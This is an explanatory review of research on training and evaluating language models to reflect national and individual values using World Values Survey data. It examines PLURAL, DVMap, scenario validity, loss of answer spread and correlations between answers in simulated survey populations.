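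So most of the national differences remained after the rewriting. The 78.0 percent may also include differences that did not come from the survey answers. The writing models knew each person's country, and they could have given an Indian respondent stereotypically "Indian" replies regardless of that person's survey answers. Subtracting one reply from the other removes details that appear in both, but not a stereotype that appears only in the preferred reply. The researchers could test for this by giving the writing models another Indian respondent's answers and seeing how much the results change.

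They also read 50 random triplets and found that 49 matched the person's answers. Most of the failures they noticed were in details, such as Western names in a Malaysian story and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Within countries, people differed about as much in the triplets as in the survey, and similar people rarely got near-identical prompts.

### Results of training on PLURAL

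The researchers trained a separate adapter for each of the five countries, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the dispreferred one. For each triplet, training tries to reduce

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities from the model in training and the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a setting, here 0.1. At the start the two models are the same, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626.

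The model learns from whatever distinguishes the two replies. If the dispreferred reply were badly written, the model would learn to write better but learn little about values. The instructions therefore require a strong argument on both sides.

The main test used GLOBE, the separate study of managers' values. Llama-3.1-8B answered 900 dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions. One dilemma was whether to give everyone the same bonus or give the best workers more. GPT-5 Mini scored each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average for each dimension with the country's real score.

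Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). The 27.7 percent is the improvement over the model with no steering, although the abstract describes the comparison as being with "strong baselines". Telling the model where the user was from reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent. This prompt is a fairly weak alternative, since a similar sentence did worst of the three country framings that Wedgwood and colleagues compared.

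To test whether real survey answers were necessary, the researchers also made similar training data for India from PersonaHub, a collection of invented personas, using the same writing models and two stages.

| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 triplets from invented personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 triplets from survey respondents | 1.069 | 18.1% |
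| All triplets from survey respondents | 0.943 | 27.7% |

This is good evidence that the survey helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the questions and how much from the answers. For PLURAL, the writing models received questions about values along with the real answers, while for PersonaHub they received only a persona. PLURAL's advantage could therefore come partly from covering more relevant subjects. Giving the writing models the same questions and letting them guess the answers would separate the two effects.

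Even the best version was off by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. The gains were smaller for other models, at 6.7 and 6.0 percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on Brazil, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for them. The trained models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries, so much of the improvement probably came from a shift common to all five.

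Training did not reduce general knowledge. The Brazilian version scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.2 percent before training. Llama, by contrast, lost some general knowledge after training on reworded WVS questions, though the two teams trained and scored their models differently.

Human judges also generally preferred the trained models. The researchers showed 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies and asked which was more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model's reply over the original model's was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant.

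Another 72 people compared PLURAL with a model trained on Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes that dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by human annotators in five countries. PLURAL won 62 percent of the time in India and 52 percent in Brazil, but the combined 57 percent was not statistically significant. In these two countries, synthetic examples from 100 respondents did at least as well as a larger set of human judgements.

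These percentages probably overstate the difference a user would notice, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most. Most of the judges in India and Brazil were men, and more than half in each country were under 30. They were judging what is typical of their country, so a reply could win by fitting a stereotype. They also said which reply better matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report those results.

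### DVMap and its consensus filter

In DVMap, published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues kept the multiple-choice questions and trained models to reason from a person's background to the answer. Each example pairs 11 of a person's demographic attributes with one of the 16 WVS questions. The model first reasons about how the attributes bear on the question, then evaluates each option and picks one.

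For each example, the model makes eight attempts. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the survey and 0 if it doesn't, plus a small bonus for following the format. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If three of the eight match, the average is 0.375 before any bonus, so those three become more likely.

The researchers wanted to train only on groups whose members agree. They looked for people with identical profiles and measured their disagreement on each question with Shannon entropy:

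$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of those people who chose option *i*. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, and the filter discards everything above 0. Zhu and colleagues call the remaining data "high-consensus". The table applies the rule to four invented groups.

| People with the same profile | Their answers to one question | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
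| 1 | one answer | 0 | kept |
| 2 | both the same | 0 | kept |
| 2 | different | 1 | discarded |
| 10 | nine the same, one different | 0.47 | discarded |

The filter keeps a single person's answer but discards a group in which nine of ten agree, although the group is much better evidence of a consensus. Only 32.8 percent of the samples share a profile with anyone else, and the other 67.2 percent pass automatically because there is nobody to disagree. The filter removed 9.2 percent of samples. If these percentages have the same base, about three-quarters of the remaining data rest on one respondent per profile.

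Common profiles are also less likely to pass the rule. Suppose 90 percent of people with the same profile would give the same answer. Two of them will agree about 82 percent of the time, but ten will all agree only about 35 percent of the time. Adding more attributes to the profiles would leave fewer people with a match, so more data would pass. With enough attributes, every person would have a unique profile and pass automatically. A filter that required at least ten people and 80 percent agreement would better fit the name "consensus", though it would leave far fewer examples.

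The next table shows what each part of the method added for Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.3% |
| No training, but with the reasoning steps | 43.5% |
| Training with free reasoning | 46.2% |
| Training with partial reward for near misses | 46.3% |
| Training with majority answers from divided groups | 46.5% |
| Full method | 47.9% |

The filter accounts for 1.4 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement is noise, but their alternative to the filter replaced each divided group's answers with the majority answer, so they never tested training on the disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested this with ratings of toxic text. Keeping the raters' disagreement reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. The two results are compatible because majority voting did worse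 in both.

On a test of 6,240 questions with new demographic profiles, the 8-billion-parameter version of DVMap scored 48.6 percent and GPT-4o, a much more expensive model from 2024, scored 48.5 percent. The difference is about six answers, so the two are tied. DVMap had a somewhat lower Wasserstein distance from the real answers (0.132 compared with 0.142). A small model that matches GPT-4o is useful for a developer with a limited budget, but both models gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

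Five of the 16 questions measure what the paper itself classifies as perceptions, rather than values. These perceptions include how happy people are, how satisfied they are with their finances and how corrupt they think their country is. Agarwal and colleagues excluded descriptive questions from PLURAL because the answers don't indicate what an AI system should recommend.

Training helped on countries outside the training data, as described earlier, but hardly at all on the seven new questions that Zhu and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose by 13.0 points on confidence in the courts, fell by 6.0 on trust in strangers and changed by 0 to 3.2 points on the others. Without the courts question, the average gain would be zero. The training data included confidence in the police, which often goes with confidence in the courts, and trust in people one knows, which is much less closely related to trust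 in strangers.

Training directly on survey answers can also move errors from one group to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a test on 63 demographic personas from three countries. The researchers trained Bielik, a Polish model, on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five personas whose answers it had predicted worst. All five improved, and the average error fell by 16.8 percent. But the model's worst predictions shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people, which a developer who checked only the five personas would have missed.

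### Do survey answers predict choices in written scenarios?

PLURAL rests on the assumption that a person's survey answer indicates which advice they would prefer in a concrete situation. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't check this with the respondents because they are anonymous. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested a similar assumption on new people in June 2026.

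Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas based on the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees can choose, and the reader has to support or oppose the change. Then 65 people in Vietnam answered the ten questions and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each question.

The researchers tested whether a person's survey answer predicted each choice. They also correlated the answer with how many of the three matching dilemmas had the expected choice.

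| Survey item | Correlation with choices | Significant on at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | yes |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | yes |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | yes |
| Autonomy index | 0.41 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.20 | no |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | no |
| National pride | 0.12 | no |
| Abortion | 0.07 | yes |
| Post-materialist index | −0.11 | no |
| Trust in people | −0.30 | yes |

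Dang and colleagues count six of the ten items as successes. One of the six, trust, has a negative correlation, so people who gave more trusting survey answers tended to make less trusting choices. Another, abortion, passed the other test but not the correlation test. The remaining four have a clear correlation in the expected direction, and only homosexuality passed both tests. With 65 people from one country, the study could easily have missed weaker correlations, but it gives no reason to assume that every survey answer predicts what a person would choose in a scenario.

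Inspecting the dilemmas had not revealed the problem. Two people and a language model had checked all 300 in the test set for relevance, balance and realism, and 98.7 percent passed by majority vote. The researchers suggest that some dilemmas no longer matched the survey question. Those for happiness, for instance, made people choose between happiness and duty instead of asking how happy they were. The check of 50 triplets from PLURAL was the same kind of inspection, so it can't show whether the respondents would have chosen the preferred replies.

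PLURAL excludes descriptive questions, which should prevent the mistake with happiness. A similar test of PLURAL would be fairly cheap. New participants could answer the survey questions, and the researchers could generate triplets from their answers. The researchers could then ask the participants to pick a reply without telling them which one the model had marked as preferred.

Errors can also enter before any scenario exists. For another experiment, Dang and colleagues wrote national profiles from average WVS answers, describing the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy". Large majorities in both countries say they are happy, so the researchers probably read the scale backwards.

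### Answers that endorse bribery or unequal rights

Agarwal and colleagues kept controversial survey answers in PLURAL, such as that accepting a bribe can be justifiable or that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They did not want to impose their own values on the data, and they leave users of the dataset to decide how to handle such answers.

In the survey, an 8 on the bribery question records one person's opinion. PLURAL instructs the writing model to take sides and argue strongly for the chosen answer, and the second stage calls for a convincing reply. As training data, the same 8 can therefore become a persuasive argument for taking a bribe, labeled as the response the model in training should prefer.

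Developers have good reasons to keep survey answers they dislike. Without those answers, the data show a country as the developer would like it to be, and anyone who uses them to study or predict public opinion will get wrong results. Later users can filter a complete dataset themselves, but they can't restore deleted answers. It is also hard to decide which answers to remove. The questionnaire lists bribery together with divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and people in different countries disagree about which of these are wrong. Dropping the whole group would remove some of the questions on which countries differ most.

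The case for filtering starts from the difference between representing a population and advising a person. A chatbot that recommends hiring a man over a better-qualified woman harms her even if most people in the country would approve, and she may well be among the many who disagree. Bribery is a crime in most of the countries where respondents called it justifiable, so a user who followed advice to bribe someone could also go to prison. Respondents also did not agree to have a machine repeat their interview answers as advice to millions of people.

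Whether to include objectionable survey answers in the training data should depend on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict survey results or simulate a population should be trained on them. For a general assistant, a developer should leave out answers that recommend breaking the law in ways that harm others or denying someone equal treatment, but keep answers on contested questions of private life, such as divorce. The assistant can still describe the omitted opinions accurately. If a user in a country where officials expect payments asks how to get a permit, it can explain that many people there see such payments as normal, warn about the risks and suggest a legal route. Releasing the full dataset with labels on the objectionable triplets would serve both purposes.

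Keeping the answers doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt them. After training on PLURAL, scores on GLOBE's gender equality dimension barely changed on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' existing safety training works against replies that favour unequal rights. A developer shouldn't rely on this, because an average over five countries and 100 dilemmas could hide individual replies that got worse. The models that wrote the triplets also have safety training and may have softened the most objectionable answers. The manual check covered 50 triplets spread over 41 question groups, so it would have included only one or two about bribery, too few to show whether this happened.

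## Loss of variety and of the links between answers

A model can become better at predicting people's answers while becoming a worse imitation of the population. Suppose ten people answer a four-point question. Six choose 1, two choose 2, one chooses 3 and one chooses 4. A model that guesses 1 for everybody is right 60 percent of the time, but it predicts a population in which nobody disagrees. A model that assigns the correct mix of answers to people at random reproduces the population's distribution exactly, but is right only 42 percent of the time on average.

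Spread retention measures what the first guesser loses:

$$\text{spread retention} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of the human answers}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the human answers, and 0 means that the model gives everyone the same answer. The ten human answers have a standard deviation of 1.00. The third guesser in the table knows which six people chose 1 and guesses 2 for the other four.

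| Method | Correct guesses | Spread retention |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 60% | 0 |
| Right mix of answers, handed out at random | 42% | 1 |
| 1 for the six who chose it, 2 for the others | 80% | 0.49 |

The third guesser knows the most about these people, yet its guesses have only half the spread of their real answers. Low spread retention is therefore a fault in a simulated population, but not always in a prediction about one person.

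### Accuracy and spread in 16 models

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured accuracy and spread retention on 10,000 respondent–question pairs from wave 7 of the WVS, covering 12 countries. A profile of about 60 words gave each respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in people, community involvement and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

Ziaei tested eleven models as they were and trained five others on WVS answers to 15 questions. The test used six other questions: the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Each model gave its single most likely answer. The table shows some of the results, with the Wasserstein distance in scale points.

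| Method | Accuracy | Spread retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | not reported |
| Commonest answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
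| Qwen, supervised training on WVS | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, DPO on WVS | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO on WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Ziaei writes that every model falls between the two methods in the first rows, but 12 of the 16 are less accurate than the first method, which uses neither a model nor a profile. The best model, Tulu 3, kept half of the spread in human answers (a quarter of the variance). Training still brought its answers closer to the population's overall, reducing the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, because better-placed answers outweighed the loss of spread.

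The loss was very uneven across countries. The trained Tulu model kept between 70 and 87 percent of the spread of answers in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 25 percent in Kenya, 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria. Yet it was more accurate for Nigeria (60.9 percent) than for the United States (53.1 percent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it represents Nigerians better than Americans.

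On wife-beating, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked. This was right for 79 percent of them, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o's answers also didn't vary on this question. Ziaei suggests the models have learned the socially desirable answer, but it is also the most common one, so we can't tell from this question whether a model is avoiding an offensive answer or making the safest guess.

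### Where the spread disappears

Tulu 3 is useful for finding the cause because its developers released the model after each stage of training. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model trained only to continue text.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread retention: all | Five Western countries | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised training on instructions | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
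| DPO on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, then trained on WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Half of the spread disappeared in the first stage, which raised accuracy by less than a point. The gap between the Western countries and the others also appeared in that stage, before the model had seen any survey data. Ziaei gave the base model a plainer prompt because it can't follow chat instructions, and this may explain part of the change. The base model had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the 16 models, at 0.52, so someone simulating a population might do as well with it as with the most accurate model.

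Ziaei then tried to restore the spread by sampling from the models' probabilities instead of taking their most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, sampling changed only 3.7 percent of the trained Tulu model's answers and raised spread retention from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model put nearly all its probability on one option. Ziaei didn't try higher temperatures or the correction described earlier that widens the answers while keeping their average.

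Reinforcement learning didn't help either. Rewarding Qwen for matching the respondent's answer changed almost nothing. A second reward, based on how many people in the country had given the answer, raised accuracy to 47.5 percent but cut spread retention to 0.21, because it favors always choosing the most common answer. If 50 percent of people choose A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, the reward is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. A model that copies the population's mix gets an average reward of 0.76, while one that always chooses A gets 1.

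Mixing two models worked better. Ziaei drew 5 percent of the mixture's answers from the small Qwen model without survey training and the other 95 percent from the trained Tulu model. On the 8,005 pairs reserved for this test, spread retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 percent. For Nigeria, spread retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

But noise can also raise spread retention. Nigerians' answers about wife-beating have a standard deviation of 1.99. If a model answers 1 for everyone and a developer changes a random 5 percent of the answers to 10, the standard deviation becomes 1.96. Spread retention rises from 0 to 0.99, although the new answers don't reflect who in Nigeria holds which view. A developer should also check the Wasserstein distance. In Ziaei's test, mixing improved that distance only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

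Asking for percentages can also produce too much spread. When Ziaei used GPT-4o to generate an answer distribution for each profile and drew one answer from each, spread retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and accuracy fell from 51.2 to 39.5 percent. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the simulated answers had twice the spread of the real ones.

### Why some training narrows the answers

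Ziaei argues that standard training pushes a model towards the average answer for each profile. That would be true if training penalised squared error, but supervised training normally uses cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the answer a person chose. Suppose 60 percent of people with the same profile say yes. A model that predicts 60 percent has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 90 percent has a loss of 0.98. A model therefore minimises its loss by learning the real split, provided there is enough data.

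Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small models with answers from the WVS and two American surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For a 60–40 split this is 0.52, and for a 90–10 split it is 0.82. Before training, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human answers. With enough supervised training, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that

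$$|C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{D(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution *P* to the model's distribution *Q*, in natural logarithms. Cross-entropy training reduces $D$, so a model that learns the human distribution well enough can't keep the wrong amount of variety.

Simulated answers can vary almost as much as human answers and still be distributed differently. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), training raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 for human answers, but the two distributions still differed significantly on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

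DPO, the method behind Ziaei's most accurate model, works differently. Ziaei paired each person's answer with a different answer from someone else. On a yes-or-no question with a 60–40 split, yes is the preferred answer in 60 percent of the pairs. In the DPO formula given earlier for PLURAL, the loss is lowest when

$$\beta \times \text{change in the log odds of yes} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

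Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the log odds should rise by 8.1, multiplying the odds by more than 3,000. If training ran to completion, a model that began at 50 percent would end above 99.9 percent. One pass through the data may stop well short of that, but the calculation shows how DPO can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. Such near-certainty would explain why sampling at a temperature of 1 barely changed the answers.

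### Differences between countries after training

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found large losses with supervised training too. They tested six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 31 WVS questions, using personas based on the demographics of 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. They trained each model on answers from 20 people per country, about 8,100 answers in all, with each question worded three ways.

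The alignment score is the average similarity between a model's answer and the real person's, from 0 for answers at opposite ends of a scale to 100 for identical answers. The diversity score is the average dissimilarity between answers from personas in different countries. Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but the variety of the answers collapsed.

| Measure | People | Models before training | Models after training |
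|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 3.9–10.0 |
| Share choosing the commonest human answer | 50.0% | 38.5–41.6% | 47.6–57.7% |
| Number of options used per question | 3.61 | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.65 |

After training, most of the models gave the same answer for nearly every persona on many questions. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data made little difference. These results are compatible with those of Skobelev and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues trained on far less data and recorded only each model's most likely answer. For a model that has perfectly learned a 60–40 split in favor of yes, that answer is always yes.

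The models didn't always choose the majority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every respondent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cautious middle option that stays close to most people's answers. However, an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers, so "somewhat" would have scored better. The models seem to have learned this question badly.

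The diversity score also mixes differences between countries with differences among people within a country. If two countries are both evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a random person from one will disagree with a random person from the other half the time. The score is then 50, even though both countries have the same split. So the fall in diversity shows that the personas became more alike, but not how much of the loss was in differences between countries.

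PLURAL's separate adapters give a cleaner measure of national differences, because Agarwal and colleagues compared the averages for each country. On the nine GLOBE dimensions, the real profiles of the five countries are 0.494 points apart on average, while the five trained models are 0.089 apart, or 18 percent of the real gap, as mentioned earlier. Some of the 0.089 could be noise in the models' replies and their scoring, so the true gap between the models may be smaller.

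Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the training on the same data with supervised learning, using only the preferred replies. The models kept 23 percent of the difference after one pass through the data and still only 30 percent after two, though a third pass might have recovered more. The survey-based examples therefore contain more national variation than DPO transferred to the models.

### Comparing correlations between questions

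A simulated population can have the right spread of answers to every question and still combine them wrongly, as in the earlier example of trust and petitions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 193 questions from wave 7 of the WVS and ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and older people.

They compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, represent these groups. One was a prompt telling it to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of adapters trained on posts from Reddit forums such as one where people put questions to Germans. Each version answered every question 500 times. The comparison of correlations works as follows:

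1. Calculate each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation across the ten groups. If the groups that rate God as more important also want more respect for authority, the correlation is positive.
3. Do the same with the model's answers.
4. Compare the two lists of correlations, to see whether the same pairs of questions go together and how far apart the values are.

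The table gives the results for questions and for 12 broader topics. "Pattern" is the correlation between the two lists, where 1 is a perfect match, and "error" is the typical gap between their values.

| Source of the answers | Questions: pattern | Questions: error | Topics: pattern | Topics: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Reddit posts | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompt | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
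| Human averages, shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

For eight of the ten groups, the trained adapters matched the human answer distributions on single questions more closely than prompting did. Prompting narrowed the range of answers. It gave the same answer in all 500 attempts for 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, compared with 25 for the adapters. But prompting reproduced the pattern of correlations between answers slightly better.

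Williams and colleagues suggest that this is because each group has its own adapter. Training can move the German adapter in one direction and the conservative one in another, and nothing keeps the groups in the right order. A persona prompt uses one model for all ten groups, so whatever that model has learned about how they differ applies to every answer. Variety within a group hardly matters here, because the correlations use only averages. A model that portrays conservatives as more religious than they are can still correctly place them above liberals on both religion and authority.

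Neither method did well, and the adapters were trained on Reddit posts rather than survey answers, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on the WVS. The test also has the limitation Robinson described, that correlations between group averages may not hold among individuals. Phi-3 answered each question separately, so the study has no simulated people whose answers to different questions could be correlated.

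### Links that are too strong

Studies that simulate whole people find that the simulated people's opinions are too strongly correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographics, party and ideology of each respondent in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people as among the real respondents. Party also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among the real respondents. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only leading commercial model in the study, had the largest excess on both measures, so the problem is not limited to small models.

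Common remedies are to raise the temperature, ask for mixed opinions or add a life story. These reduce the correlations mainly by making the answers more random. The effect follows from a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$$

Here $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two answers, the share of each answer's variation that persists when the person answers again. If two simulated opinions correlate at 0.6 and half of the variation in each answer is random, the observed correlation is 0.3. That correlation may match the human figure, but the simulated people will contradict themselves in a second interview. With one model, these remedies reduced reliability to between 33 and 59 percent of the human level over ten days.

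Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person fixed departures from their party's positions, and give more of them to people who rarely follow politics. They then adjust the answers to match published percentages for each party. When reliability was close to that of human respondents, this method gave the smallest error in the correlations between answers for both open models they tested, on all three surveys. Because the departures are random, they make the simulated public more realistic but can't identify which real Republicans support higher taxes.

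A developer with respondent-level data can use real combinations of answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains one model on separate answers, to learn how common each is, and a second on each respondent's linked answers, to learn how they go together. The WVS files contain the linked answers this training needs, but GlobalOpinionQA does not.

### Which losses affect an individual's profile

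For a profile of one person, the spread of a population's answers matters less than whether the model responds to what the profile says. People with the same profile still disagree, and a single answer per profile can't show that disagreement. Ziaei estimated that a model that gave each profile the exact average answer of everyone who shares it would keep only 31 percent of the human spread. Tulu's overall figure of 50 percent is therefore not evidence that it ignores individual differences.

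The figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are more worrying, because they are below even this benchmark. In Nigeria, the profiles would support 31 percent of the spread, but the model showed 11 percent. Ziaei concludes that the model discards information in the profiles. The comparison isn't exact, since the benchmark uses averages and the model had to choose one option. If the same answer is the most common among every kind of Nigerian, the most accurate model would always give that answer and show no spread. A developer can test directly whether the model uses the profiles by giving it two Nigerian profiles with opposite values and checking whether its advice changes.

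Overly strong links between answers harm individual users more directly. A profile never covers everything, so the model has to infer the user's other opinions. If it overestimates how closely opinions are linked, a user who says she is religious may get advice that assumes she opposes divorce. Too little variety in the answers to each question does less damage here, because the profile or the user can supply the missing view.

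Shrinking the differences between countries matters mainly when a developer relies on a separate default for each country. Users in Japan and Zimbabwe may then get much the same advice from models that are supposed to reflect different values.

Which losses matter in a simulated population depends on what it is used for. Someone who needs only a national average can tolerate a narrow spread of answers if the average is right. Estimating how many people hold a minority view requires the right spread, and estimating how many religious people accept divorce also requires the right links between answers. Adding random noise can improve the estimate of how many people hold a minority view, but in a personal assistant it would give some users advice based on values they don't hold.
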